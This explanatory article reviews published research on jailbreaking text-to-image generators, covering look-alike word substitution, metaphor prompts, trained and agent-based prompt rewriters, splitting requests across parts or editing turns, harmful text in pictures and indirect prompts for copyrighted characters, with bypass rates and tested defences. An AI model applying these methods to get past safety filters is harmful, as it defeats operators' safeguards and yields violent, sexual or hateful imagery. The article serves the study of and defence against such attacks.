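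Midjourney 5.0 refused all 30 plainly worded sexual prompts that Ba and colleagues had collected from a web forum. They then made 276 adversarial prompts for pictures of four politicians with weapons or blood. Midjourney accepted 88% of the weapon prompts and 54.3% of the blood prompts. Among the blood prompts, it accepted all the handmade ones and 87.5% of ChatGPT's, but only 7.5% of those based on Midjourney's own descriptions.

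Passing the filter did not guarantee an unsafe picture. Q16, one of the detectors in the MMA-Diffusion tests, classified 52.9% of the resulting weapon pictures and 63.5% of the blood pictures as unsafe. These shares probably refer only to accepted prompts, in which case about 47% of all weapon prompts and 34% of all blood prompts led to an unsafe picture.

In a larger test with 36 prompts and 400 pictures for each, the pictures often lost part of the intended meaning. Q16 rated 81.0% of the weapon pictures unsafe, but only 38.4% were both unsafe and recognizable as the intended politician to a face-matching program. Two of the researchers checked small samples by eye and judged about half of the pictures harmful.

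The prompts transferred only partly to DALL·E 2, which produced disturbing scenes but no recognizable politicians, probably because OpenAI had removed pictures of politicians from the training data. Ba and colleagues reported the weakness to Midjourney in August 2023 and to Stability AI in March 2024. They found that the risk from these particular prompts had fallen significantly by version 6 of Midjourney.

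Huang and colleagues turned one kind of substitution into a general rule. Their Perception-guided Jailbreak, presented in 2025 at AAAI, a large AI conference, looks for things that resemble each other in a picture but have unrelated names. Suppose a service bans pictures of the moon. A round paper lantern in a night sky may look much the same, yet "lantern" and "moon" are far apart in meaning. For an unsafe word u and a substitute s, the rule is

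sim(P(u), P(s)) ≈ 1 and sim(S(u), S(s)) ≪ 1

where P stands for how the thing looks to a person and S for what the words mean. Nobody has a formula for P, so the method asks a language model to guess. The first instruction failed because GPT-4 proposed words with similar spelling, and Huang and colleagues had to explain what they meant by visual similarity.

Writing the prompt takes 5.5 seconds on average, compared with 278 seconds for SneakyPrompt in the same test, and requires no queries to the image model. An operator can't easily stop the attack with a word list, because blocking "lantern" would also block harmless requests for lanterns.

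In a test of 100 prompts, six generators accepted an average of 91.5%, whether or not the resulting pictures were unsafe. The open model Stable Diffusion XL accepted every prompt from every attack, so it evidently had no working prompt filter. Without it, the average is 89.8%. DALL·E 3 was the strictest, accepting 72%.

In a larger test with 1,000 prompts, the method did worst on sexual content, as the older attacks had. DALL·E 2 accepted 57.0% of the reworded sexual prompts and DALL·E 3 accepted 60.5%, while the other four generators accepted at least 91.5%. The language model GPT-4o still recognized more than half of the rewritten prompts, missing 43.8% of them compared with 12.2% of the originals.

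Huang and colleagues did not try to get past image checkers, which they consider less common and easier to beat. Their method has no way to get past a good one, because a more convincing look-alike makes the picture more closely resemble what the checker is meant to block.

Metaphor moves the wording further from the target. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the party game Taboo, in which one player describes a thing without naming it and another guesses. Here the language model writes the description and the image model interprets it. In the paper's harmless example, an airplane is described as a flying giant made of steel. As with SneakyPrompt, a prompt succeeds if the service accepts it and the picture is similar enough to the target.

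One copy of a language model finds a metaphor, a second finds a setting that makes the metaphor's meaning clear, and a third combines the two into a prompt. This produces many candidates, so a small statistical model learns from the results of earlier queries to predict which one is most likely to work, and the program sends that one next. The attacker needs black-box access and a separate model that measures how well a picture matches a text, but doesn't need to know what kind of defence the service uses.

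Zhang and colleagues tested four generators, including DALL·E 3, with 14 defences, some of which were separate filters and others changes to the image model itself. They report that their attack succeeded more often and needed fewer queries than six earlier attacks, and that even GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't reliably recognize the metaphors from the text. The image model doesn't interpret them reliably either, so one run may produce an airplane and the next a metal giant with wings. They attribute the unsafe pictures to this "probabilistic interpretation" of the hidden meaning.

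### Language models that learn to reword

In these three attacks, the researchers chose the type of disguise. PromptTune instead lets a language model choose it and can train the model on the disguises that work. Jiang and colleagues published the method in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

The simplest version uses an open language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, without further training. It rewrites each target prompt once, in about 3.6 seconds, and needs no access to the target system, though the trained versions do. To collect training examples, Jiang and colleagues had the model write two rewrites of an unsafe prompt and sent both to an image generator with a filter. If at least one passed and its picture was close enough to the target, the better rewrite became the preferred answer. If neither did, they discarded both.

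They then trained the language model by direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less so. They used 66,000 prompts, and two versions of each would come to 132,000 queries. After this training, the model rewrites new prompts without querying the image generator, so "query-free" describes the finished tool but not its preparation. Sending that many forbidden requests to a hosted service would be expensive and conspicuous. An attacker could instead train against a filter on their own computer, but would then have to rely on the rewrites also working against the hosted service.

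The table shows the lowest and highest bypass rates across three sets of 100 sexual prompts, with one rewrite per prompt. The image generator was SDXL-Turbo, a fast open version of Stable Diffusion XL.

| Filter | No attack | MMA-Diffusion | PromptTune, untrained | PromptTune, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 9–46% | 27–59% | 70–91% | 97–100% |
| Text classifier | 10–15% | 0–5% | 23–29% | 70–83% |
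| Image classifier | 18–53% | 26–64% | 59–75% | 66–85% |

Simply asking a language model to rephrase a request got it past the word list most of the time. Training the model helped most against the text classifier, roughly tripling the bypass rate. It helped much less against the image classifier, whose output depends on the picture.

The method was weakest against MACE, a defence that removes unsafe concepts from the image model. MACE does not block prompts, so Jiang and colleagues measured how closely the model's pictures matched the target prompts. Compared with the plain requests, the untrained rewrites matched slightly less well and the trained ones only slightly better. All these tests concerned sexual content on a single open model, and none involved a hosted service.

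A trained rewriter can also give another attack a better starting point. When SneakyPrompt began its search from PromptTune's prompts, its bypass rate against the text classifier rose from 46–88% to at least 96% on all three sets, and its average number of queries fell from 5.6–10.5 to 2.3–3.6.

JailFuzzer, the attack by Dong and colleagues, collects experience in a written memory as it runs, without changing the language model's weights. The name comes from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs to see which ones make it fail.

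Two agents, language models with a memory and tools, share the work. The first, which can process pictures as well as text, checks whether a filter blocked the prompt. If so, it studies earlier successes and writes several new versions. If the service returned a picture that doesn't match the target well enough, it writes versions that are closer in meaning. The second agent imitates the service's filter, using earlier refusals and successes as examples, and scores each version. Only the highest-scoring version goes to the service. Prompts that still fail after a few attempts go back into the pool, and the program retries them later, when its memory contains more successes.

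The attacker needs black-box access and enough computing power to run both agents. Dong and colleagues used open models such as LLaVA and Vicuna because GPT-4's safeguards would have blocked the task. Huang and colleagues, however, used GPT-4 for the rewording.

Dong and colleagues tested JailFuzzer with SneakyPrompt's target prompts and filters on three versions of Stable Diffusion. JailFuzzer bypassed most filters every time, using an average of 4.6 queries. It was least successful against the text classifier, which it bypassed with 82% to 90% of the prompts, using 12.6 queries on average. Against the filter for cats and dogs, it succeeded with 94% to 97% of the prompts and needed 6 to 10 queries. Dong and colleagues had to tell the agents what that filter blocked, because a language model is unlikely to predict a ban on cats, though it can predict one on violence.

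When Dong and colleagues sent successful prompts again with a new random seed, all of them passed the text filters, but only 50% to 69% passed the checks that involve the picture. About half passed Stable Diffusion's original checker a second time, compared with 69.35% for SneakyPrompt in its own study. Fluent wording doesn't make a picture that narrowly passed more likely to pass again.

On DALL·E 3, JailFuzzer succeeded with about 80% of 100 prompts, using roughly 15 queries for each. An attempt counted as a success if it passed the filter and the picture reached a minimum CLIP similarity to the target. But measured by FID, the pictures were no closer to real unsafe images (305 to 309) than pictures of cats and dogs are (299.06). Dong and colleagues attribute this to DALL·E 3's distinctive style. Style may explain part of the distance, but the 80% success rate is weak evidence that the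 pictures were unsafe.

### Passing the filter and keeping the meaning

Suppose a filter bans cats, and the target prompt asks for a cat asleep on a windowsill. If an attacker replaced "cat" with "kitten", the prompt might pass the filter only 10% of the time, but every resulting picture would show a cat. "A small furry pet" might pass 60% of the time, and 70% of the resulting pictures might show a cat, the rest a rabbit or a hamster. "Something warm" might pass 95% of the time, but only 10% of the resulting pictures might show a cat, the rest a blanket or a loaf of bread.

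Multiplying the two rates gives success rates of 10%, 42% and 9.5%. The vaguest wording has the highest bypass rate but the lowest success rate. Vaguer wording can therefore make an attack look more successful when a paper reports only how many prompts passed the filter.

Dong and colleagues measured the trade-off on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by varying how similar a picture had to be to the target before JailFuzzer could stop. At the loosest of five similarity requirements, every prompt succeeded, after an average of 4.05 queries. At the strictest, 90.82% succeeded, after an average of 23.16. Recovering most of the lost meaning therefore took nearly six times as many queries.

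The choice of language model has a similar effect. Huang and colleagues had three models reword requests for DALL·E 3, then compared the pictures with the original requests to measure how much of the requested content appeared.

| Rewording by | Sexual prompts accepted | Similarity | Violent prompts accepted | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.5% | 0.375 | 64.5% | 0.391 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 0.352 | 78.0% | 0.371 |
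| Tongyi Qianwen | 79.5% | 0.335 | 85.5% | 0.330 |

In both categories, the model whose prompts passed the filters most often also wrote the prompts furthest from the original request. Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen had the highest acceptance rate, probably in part because its prompts were milder.

When Jiang and colleagues trained PromptTune with a learning rate ten times higher, its bypass rate against the text classifier rose from 70–83% to 92–93%, but the resulting pictures were less like those the unfiltered generator made from the target prompts.

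Occasionally a substitute is better than the original word both at getting past the filter and at conveying the meaning. Ba and colleagues found that Midjourney often drew no gore even when a prompt that mentioned blood got through. For one politician, the Q16 classifier rated 27.3% of such pictures unsafe, compared with 50.8% when substitutes were chosen by hand and 56.5% when ChatGPT chose them. Image models sometimes respond better to a substitute than to the plain word, so replacing the word doesn't necessarily lose any meaning.

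### Rewording by hand

All the automated methods assume some technical skill. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests how far an ordinary user can get by rewording a request by hand, without search, training or knowledge of the system. It covers five kinds of disguise: presenting the forbidden content as art, educational material, lifestyle or fashion photography, an object made of some material, or an ambiguous action in a harmless story.

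The researchers tried these disguises on Google's Gemini, OpenAI's Sora, xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen, and reported 150 attempts for each disguise. They also tried them on Stable Diffusion, which is open. The last column gives ASR-4 with Q16 as the judge.

| Disguise | Gemini | Sora | Grok | Qwen | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 62.00% | 66.67% | 69.33% | 59.67% | 53.21% |
| Education | 50.00% | 54.67% | 56.67% | 52.00% | 51.78% |
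| Lifestyle | 50.67% | 49.33% | 54.00% | 51.33% | 43.38% |
| Material | 71.33% | 74.00% | 73.67% | 69.33% | 74.47% |
| Ambiguous action | 59.33% | 62.33% | 63.00% | 58.67% | 53.28% |

The study's headline success rate of up to 74.47% is the highest in its table and comes from one disguise on an open model, scored by one judge on the best of four pictures. With a single picture per prompt, the rate was 54.95%. For the best of four, the rates under the other two judges were 66.89% with MHSC and 73.55% with Stable Diffusion's own checker. By the same measure and on the same model, SneakyPrompt reached 33.68% to 44.82%, and MMA-Diffusion, which uses the text encoder's gradients, reached 75.77% to 79.14%. The best manual disguise therefore nearly matched MMA-Diffusion.

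Lifestyle framing was the least effective disguise on every model except Gemini, where educational framing had one fewer success in 150 attempts. On Stable Diffusion with a single picture, lifestyle framing succeeded 13.71% to 17.89% of the time. Much like prompt dilution, it surrounds the sensitive element with so much other detail that the image model may leave it out.

The rates for the hosted services are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Four of the 20 rates can't come from 150 attempts, because they would require counting half an attempt as a success. They would fit 300 attempts, or the average of two judges' verdicts on 150. Mustafa and colleagues used safety checkers and their own inspection to decide what counted as a success. They also don't report how often the same services fulfilled the plain requests, so the table doesn't show how much the disguises raised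 the success rate.

Four of the five disguises did better on most of the hosted services than on Stable Diffusion, although the services screen requests and Stable Diffusion generated four pictures per prompt. The most likely explanation is that the prompts and judging differed. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers adapted prompts from an existing collection. For the services, they were free to choose "various prompts" that fitted each disguise.

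The filter may have correctly allowed some of the pictures counted as successes. A service may permit nudity in art or medical illustrations that a detector like Q16 marks as unsafe. To separate permitted pictures from real evasions, the judges would have to compare each one with the rules of the service that produced it.

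## Splitting a request into parts that each look harmless

An attacker can also divide a request for a banned image into parts that are harmless on their own. If a service bans pictures of birthday parties, a user could describe a cake with candles, people in paper hats and balloons on the wall, without mentioning a party. They could ask for people around an empty table and add the cake in a later edit. Or they could ask for a family dinner with a banner that reads "forty today". A filter that checks each part separately would block none of them, although the finished picture shows a birthday party.

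### Describing a scene element by element

*Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (Deng and Chen, 2023) automates the first of these methods with the Divide-and-Conquer Attack (DACA). A language model breaks the target prompt into characters, clothing, actions, belongings and background, finds neutral descriptions for any element that is still sensitive by itself, and joins the descriptions into readable sentences. DACA doesn't query the image generator while it writes, and with GPT-4, about 28 prompts cost one dollar.

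Deng and Chen collected 100 target prompts that DALL·E 3 and Midjourney refused. Six language models turned them into 3,600 adversarial prompts for DALL·E 3. The Midjourney V6 test used only five of GPT-4's prompts for each of five themes. The table shows the bypass rates for GPT-4's prompts.

| Theme | DALL·E 3 | Midjourney V6 |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 86% | 80% |
| Blood | 65% | 60% |
| Crime | 92% | 60% |
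| Discrimination | 87% | 80% |
| Sexual content | 44% | 40% |
| Average | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The average bypass rate on DALL·E 3 ranged from 46.8% to 76.6% across six language models. With every model, sexual content had the lowest rate, followed by blood. Deng and Chen attribute the low rate for sexual content to the services' stricter rules. The pictures for these two themes also matched the target prompts less closely than those for other themes. Deng and Chen think their method divided such scenes too coarsely, without fully breaking up details such as blood, and that a finer division might make the attack more effective. A violent scene is easier to divide because the prompt can describe the attacker and the victim separately.

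Deng and Chen then picked 180 prompts that had produced good pictures and sent each to DALL·E 3 ten more times. Half of the prompts passed the safety filter all ten times. The average bypass rate ranged from 78% to 98%, depending on which language model had written the prompts, but all 180 prompts had worked before.

Deng and Chen didn't count how many of the accepted prompts produced the forbidden scene. Pictures from the re-used prompts matched the target prompts about as closely as ordinary pictures match their own prompts, but Deng and Chen had chosen those prompts based on the pictures they produced. Pictures from the first round matched the target prompts less closely.

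### Reaching a picture through successive edits

Chat services let users request changes to a generated picture. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, used this feature to spread a forbidden request over several turns. The user first asks for an acceptable picture, then has the service edit it into the forbidden one. If a service refused to draw a sign that reads "cat", a user could ask for one that reads "cart" and then have the service remove the "r". Other sequences add or replace something instead.

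The researchers started from 150 target prompts that all four services in the study had refused. A language model split them into 1,070 two-step sequences, which the researchers checked and entered by hand on the services' websites. Three people judged the results. Most of the targets were slogans, and only 19.3% of the sequences produced pictures without text.

| Service | Sequences that succeeded | Targets reached (of 50) | Success when the edit concerned a pictorial element |
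|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 54.8% | 82% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 86% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 32.5% | 62% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.6% | 60% | 11% |

The paper's headline success rate of over 60% fits the middle column, which presumably counts a target as reached if any of its sequences (about seven on average) worked. For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested five simpler tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, which reached at most 14% of the targets. Each trick had only one wording, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of editing, but even the success rates per sequence are at least about twice those of the tricks.

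Wang and colleagues extended 50 failed two-step sequences to between three and five steps, and the success rate rose with the number of steps.

Wang and colleagues argue that the method matters even though nobody needs an image generator to write a slogan on a picture. They say that generators make more vivid pictures, which people are more likely to share, and that the method also works without text. The results for pictorial elements support the claim that it works without text for OpenAI's services, but only weakly for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

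Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, describe a related attack, Inception, which relies on the service's memory of the conversation. Inception splits the target prompt into grammatical phrases and sends one per turn, and the service combines them into a single description for the image model. They reason that if a filter blocks harm scores above ω, a request with score H can pass when split into N equal parts such that H/N < ω. For example, a request scoring 0.9 would fail a threshold of 0.4, but three parts scoring 0.3 each would pass.

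Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the harm in a request is rarely spread evenly across its parts. If a single word contains all of it, the program has to replace that word with a longer description and split the description instead.

Zhao and colleagues tested Inception mainly on a chat service they had built. Its prompt filter checks each new message before the service combines it with the earlier ones, and a second filter checks the generated image. With OpenAI's moderation tools as the two filters, Inception succeeded about 32% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the best earlier attack. This result depends on the assumption that a prompt filter reads only the latest message. They also report successes on DALL·E 3 and Imagen, Google's image generator, but these successes don't show how much of the conversation the filters read.

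Neither attack hides anything from an image checker, which gets the complete picture however many turns it took to make.

### An acceptable picture with acceptable words

Some pictures are harmful only because of the words in them. Suppose a service bans mockery of cats. A picture of a cat asleep on a sofa is acceptable, and so is a sign that reads "hard at work", but together they imply that the cat is lazy. *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested requests of this kind. "Pragmatic" in the title refers to pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning.

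GPT-4 wrote the prompts, and each asks for a scene and a sign. The researchers discarded any prompt in which the scene or the sign was unsafe on its own, then kept the most harmful tenth of the rest. The final set has 1,400 prompts: 500 for hate speech, 400 for physical harm, 300 for fraud and 200 for pornography. The success rates therefore apply to prompts selected to be harmful, not to typical requests for a picture with a sign.

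GPT-4o judged the pictures from nine models. The last column shows how accurately a text-recognition program found fragments of the requested words in the pictures.

| Model | ASR | Accuracy of text fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 7.4% | 3.3% |
| DALL·E 2 | 25.1% | 4.9% |
| GlyphControl | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 38.2% | 16.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 44.4% | 18.5% |
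| DeepFloyd | 59.1% | 37.0% |
| Proteus | 62.9% | 31.4% |
| DALL·E 3 | 68.2% | 50.4% |
| OpenDalle | 69.1% | 48.4% |

Models that rendered text more legibly produced harmful combinations more often. Safe Latent Diffusion had the lowest rate mainly because its signs were illegible. Misspelled signs can still be harmful, however, because people can often understand them. This weakness is likely to grow as generators get better at drawing text, unless screening also improves.

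The figures for the two DALL·E models count only pictures that OpenAI's filters let through. For DALL·E 3, 76.9% of requests passed the filters, so about 52% of all requests led to a harmful picture, compared with about 23% for DALL·E 2.

Liu and colleagues also sent 44 of the hate speech prompts to three online services. Midjourney rejected none of them, Gen-2 rejected 4.5% and Leonardo.Ai 11.4%. Between 24.4% and 39.7% of the pictures made from accepted prompts were harmful, and Midjourney had the lowest rate.

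To test separate filters, the researchers made four harmless variants of each prompt by removing or replacing the scene or the sign. Only one prompt in five was harmful, so a filter that let everything through would be right 80% of the time. The best of the ordinary prompt filters, OpenAI's Moderation API, was right 80.3% of the time at most. Image checkers also did little better than a filter that passed everything. On hate speech, Q16 judged 65.0% of the pictures correctly, compared with 59.9% for passing every picture.

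### Harm in the text itself

The words on a sign may also be harmful on their own. Kumar (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, found that methods for suppressing unsafe scenes didn't prevent offensive text in pictures and considerably degraded harmless text. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) calls attacks that aim to produce harmful text "inscriptive" and those that aim to produce a forbidden scene "depictive".

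In *TY=>0*, Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied pictures that contain detailed harmful instructions. They call the weakness previously unreported, which is too strong given the earlier work, though they focus more narrowly on long instructions. In a preliminary test, they sent 400 harmful requests to a Gemini image model twice, asking for the answer once as text and once as a picture of text. The model fulfilled the requests for pictures 43.8 percentage points more often on average, so its training to refuse harmful text evidently didn't carry over fully to text in pictures.

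Xie and colleagues developed TYPO, an attack that automatically searches for a prompt that makes the generator write harmful text into a picture. They tested it on GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro, Qwen-Image-2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite, using two collections of harmful requests. GPT-5 rated the results from 0 to 5 for severity and practical usefulness, and a rating of at least 4 counted as a success. TYPO succeeded with 91% to 97% of the requests, after fewer than three rounds of revision on average. On GPT-Image-2, an attack cost less than $0.04.

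Without an attack, GPT-Image-2 fulfilled none of the requests, while Seedream fulfilled 29% of one collection and 34% of the other. The strongest competing method, AutoDAN-Turbo, designed for chatbots, succeeded with 73% to 90% of requests. Inception succeeded with only 19% to 34%, but this may understate what it can do, because Xie and colleagues used programming interfaces, which, according to Zhao and colleagues, don't retain earlier turns. When Xie and colleagues sent TYPO's prompts for one model unchanged to the other three, 57% to 83% still worked.

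A filter based on CLIP let 95% of these pictures through, and Q16 let 78% through while also blocking 7% of harmless pictures. Filters of this kind learn to recognize scenes, such as nudity or a wounded person, and classify the picture as a whole. A page of dangerous instructions looks much like a page of recipes, so telling them apart requires reading the text and interpreting its meaning.

### Would a check of the whole request stop these attacks?

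The evidence only partly supports the idea that these attacks work solely because filters judge the parts separately. If that were the only reason, showing a filter the whole conversation and the text in the picture would be enough to stop them.

The strongest support comes from Chain-of-Jailbreak, in which Wang and colleagues took 40 sequences that had succeeded on all four services and added an instruction to think before drawing. When asked to describe the picture before drawing it, Gemini 1.5 and 1.5 Pro stopped 55% and 48% of the attacks, but GPT-4V and GPT-4o stopped at most 3%. When asked to decide whether the picture was safe, all four models stopped at least 90%. When asked to do both, they stopped 93% to 100%.

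The models already had the whole conversation but had lacked a prompt to judge the result of the edits. However, the test included no harmless edits, so a model that refused every edit would have scored 100%. The test result may therefore partly reflect greater caution.

Checking the text in a picture also helps if the program can read it. Xie and colleagues extracted the text and passed it to Llama Guard, a language model that classifies harmful content. Only 9% of TYPO's pictures with ordinary layouts got through, but up to 81% did with unusual layouts that people can still read. The text recognition probably failed on these, since GPT-5 rated such pictures as harmful. But GPT-5 was also given the original request, which a service's checker wouldn't have.

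DACA fits the explanation less well, because it puts all its descriptions into one prompt. DALL·E 3's and Midjourney's filters received the complete request and still accepted it most of the time. Deng and Chen also had the prompts summarized before screening, and over 95% of the summaries passed. Some summaries may have lost the details that made the scene forbidden, in which case the filter was right to accept them.

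The filters likewise received the full prompts for pictures with signs. Liu and colleagues gave three language models 14 worked examples and several forms of step-by-step instruction, but none judged more than 73.9% of the prompts correctly, while accepting every prompt would have scored 80%. Accuracy doesn't show how many harmful prompts the models caught, and all three models are now old. GPT-4o did better when it judged finished pictures. It agreed with human labels on 72.9% of the harmful pictures and 75.7% of the safe ones, so a service that relied on it would still miss many harmful pictures and block many safe ones.

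*When the Editing Intent Is Split* (Ye, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of splitting more directly, with 766 harmful edits of uploaded pictures. Each edit was presented in three ways: entirely in the text prompt, entirely as an instruction inside a picture, and divided between the text and a second picture with icons. The table shows how often the service carried out the edit and produced a seriously harmful result.

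| Service | All in the text | All in the picture | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 16.01% | 55.10% | 62.14% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 37.09% | 61.36% | 71.54% |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | 43.15% | 61.44% | 62.01% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 50.19% | 73.55% | 74.02% |

Moving the whole request into a picture raised the rate by 18 to 39 points. Splitting the request added at most 10 more, and less than one point on Qwen and Seedream. Most of the weakness therefore came from the models screening instructions in pictures less effectively than instructions in text.

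A smaller test on GPT Image 2 suggests that dividing a request between icons and text makes it easier for the image model to interpret, but gets no more requests past the screening. When icons carried the whole request, the service accepted 61 of 100 requests but produced only 8 of the intended harmful edits, because it often misinterpreted the icons. When text supplied part of the request, the service accepted 57 and produced 54 of the intended edits.

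Ye and colleagues also tested checks that try to work out the complete edit. A check that read any words in the pictures and combined them with the prompt rejected 78.2% of the requests when the instruction was written out, but only 4.1% when icons replaced the words. In their best check, a model that could see all the inputs stated what the user wanted to change, how, and into what, before judging whether the result was safe. This check rejected 93.1% of the divided requests.

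The same check also rejected 89 of 100 harmless requests, so it barely separated harmful requests from harmless ones. A looser standard separated them better, rejecting 66.8% of the harmful requests and 40% of the harmless ones, but a third of the attacks still got through.

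## Describing characters and people without naming them

An image service can refuse every prompt that contains the name of Mario, Nintendo's video game hero, but its model can still draw him in response to an indirect prompt, which describes a character or person without naming them. A user may get past the filter this way unintentionally, since someone who has never heard of Mario could ask for a plumber in a video game and get him.

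### Why a few ordinary words are enough

Image models learn from captioned pictures. If many captions for pictures of Mario also contain the word "plumber", training connects that word, as well as his name, with his red cap, moustache and overalls. Deleting his name from a prompt does not remove this connection.

A combination of words can be far more specific than any of the words alone. Suppose 20,000 captions in the training data contain "plumber", and 500 of them, or 2.5%, belong to pictures of Mario. If only 520 of those captions also contain "video game", including all 500 for Mario, then 96% of the captions with both terms belong to pictures of him.

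These numbers are invented, but the effect is real. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, found that the keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. To find such keywords for other characters, they had GPT-4 list 50 per character and then ranked them in several ways. One ranking used the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the keyword and the character's name. Another counted how often the two occurred together, either in LAION, a large public collection of captioned pictures, or in text-only collections.

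The keywords chosen by counting words in LAION's captions were usually the most effective. This fits the explanation above, because developers often train image models on LAION, whereas the text collections show only which words people associate with a character in general. It doesn't prove the explanation, because He and colleagues didn't remove any captions and retrain a model to see whether the effect disappeared.

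Misspelling a character's name works much less well than describing the character. When He and colleagues replaced one random letter in each name, the model produced only 8 of 50 characters, and it produced only one when they replaced three letters. A user who misspells a name to get past a word list will therefore usually not get an image of the character.

### Fifty characters with and without their names

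He et al. chose 50 characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries in several countries. They picked popular characters because pictures of them are more likely to be in the training data, so the results may not hold for obscure characters.

No score can settle whether a picture infringes copyright, because courts decide that case by case, so He and colleagues measured only whether a viewer would recognize the figure as an existing character. They showed each picture to GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, and asked whether it contained a copyrighted character and, if so, which one. To check its answers, six of the researchers labelled 200 pictures, and GPT-4V agreed with their majority verdict 82.5% of the time. Agreement fell to 69% when the question mentioned the character's name, perhaps because the name suggested the answer, so they left it out.

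The table gives the number of characters that GPT-4V recognized in pictures from Playground v2.5, an open image model, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the results when the researchers also told the image model to avoid the character's name.

| Prompt | Characters recognized (of 50) | With the name as a term to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Character's name | 30.33 | 23.67 |
| 5 keywords from LAION captions | 19.67 | 12.33 |
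| 10 curated keywords | 14.00 | 7.00 |
| 20 curated keywords | 28.00 | 20.67 |
| 50 curated keywords | 29.67 | 16.00 |
| Description of about 60 words | 21.00 | 10.33 |

Even the name produced a recognizable character only about 60% of the time. Five keywords from captions did about two-thirds as well as the name, and 50 keywords did almost as well. The choice of words can matter more than their number, since five caption keywords produced more characters than ten curated ones. GPT-4V's errors make small differences in the table unreliable, but they can't easily explain gaps of ten characters or more.

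Among 100 descriptions of each character, those with embeddings closest to that of the character's name evoked 24 characters, and those with the furthest embeddings evoked 16. An attacker could use a public text encoder to measure this distance and choose a description before sending anything to a service. An operator could use the same measure to find prompts that are close to a character on its list.

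DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named the characters but drew some of them from 60-word descriptions. He et al. give examples but no success rate, so their evidence shows that descriptions could get past the refusals, but not how often.

### Prompt revision and negative prompts

Luxi He and colleagues tested two countermeasures that don't change the model's weights. In the first, prompt revision, GPT-4 rewrote prompts using an adapted version of DALL·E 3's instructions, which told it to replace any copyrighted character with a specific different one. This cut the number of recognized characters from 30.33 to 14.33.

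The revision of "Mario" shows why so many characters still appeared in images after their prompts were revised. GPT-4 removed the name but kept the red cap, the bushy moustache, the blue overalls and the reference to classic video games, which turned a direct request into an indirect prompt. Revisions that failed to keep the character out contained an average of 0.667 of the character's five strongest caption keywords, compared with 0.387 for revisions that worked.

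The other countermeasure was a negative prompt, a list of terms for the model to avoid. Each time a diffusion model removes noise, it can make two predictions of that noise, one with the prompt and one with the negative prompt. It then combines them as

prediction used = n + w(p − n)

where p is the prediction with the prompt, n the prediction with the negative prompt, and w the strength of the guidance. Without a negative prompt, n comes from an empty text. He and colleagues set w to 3 for Playground.

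Suppose a single number measured how strongly a prediction pushes the picture towards a red cap. For a revised prompt about a cartoon plumber, p might be 0.5. With an empty negative prompt, n might be 0.1, so the combined push is 0.1 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.3. With "Mario" as the negative prompt, n might be 0.4, and the push falls to 0.4 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.7.

The formula also shows why a negative prompt has little effect when the user's prompt is just "Mario". If both prompts are the same, p equals n and the term in brackets is zero, which cancels the amplification but leaves the ordinary prediction for Mario. This probably explains why the negative prompt removed only about 7 of the 30 characters in that case.

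The next table shows both measures for prompts that started as a character's name. The score for general traits, from 0 to 1, estimates whether the picture still shows what a user would broadly expect, such as a plumber. Pictures made from names with three wrong letters scored 0.33.

| Countermeasure | Characters recognized (of 50) | General traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.33 | 0.75 |
| Negative prompt: name | 23.67 | 0.76 |
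| Negative prompt: name and 10 keywords | 20.67 | 0.72 |
| Prompt revision | 14.33 | 0.80 |
| Prompt revision; negative prompt: name | 7.67 | 0.81 |
| Prompt revision; negative prompt: name and 10 keywords | 4.33 | 0.81 |

The two work much better together because the revision removes the name and the negative prompt counteracts the descriptive words that remain. The generic negative prompt "Copyrighted character" had no effect by itself, so the operator has to say which character to avoid. The full combination also reduced the count from 33.00 to 1.67 on Stable Diffusion XL and from 33.67 to 2.00 on DeepFloyd. It was weakest on VideoFusion, a video model, where the count fell from 28.33 to 11.33.

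These reductions apply to users who typed the character's name. For indirect prompts, the only defense He and colleagues tested was using the name as a negative prompt, which removed between 26% and 51% of the recognized characters. The people most likely to use an indirect prompt on purpose are those whose prompts the service has already refused for including the name, so the main result is least informative about them.

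The method also requires the service to identify which character an indirect prompt may evoke. He and colleagues tested a language model on 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts. It recognized 93.68% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.32% of the ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 100 described a character, the model would correctly flag about 94 of every 10,000 prompts and wrongly flag about 329. With so many false flags, it would be a poor basis for refusing requests, but a mistaken negative prompt does less harm because it only steers the picture away from a character the user did not want. Two-word prompts are probably harder to recognize than the full descriptions in this test.

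### Real people are harder to describe

Mario is easier to identify by description than a politician, because he wears the same cap and overalls almost everywhere and few other figures share them, while a dark suit and grey hair fit thousands of people. Words can describe a face only roughly, so without the politician's name an image model may draw someone similar or someone from the politician's circle.

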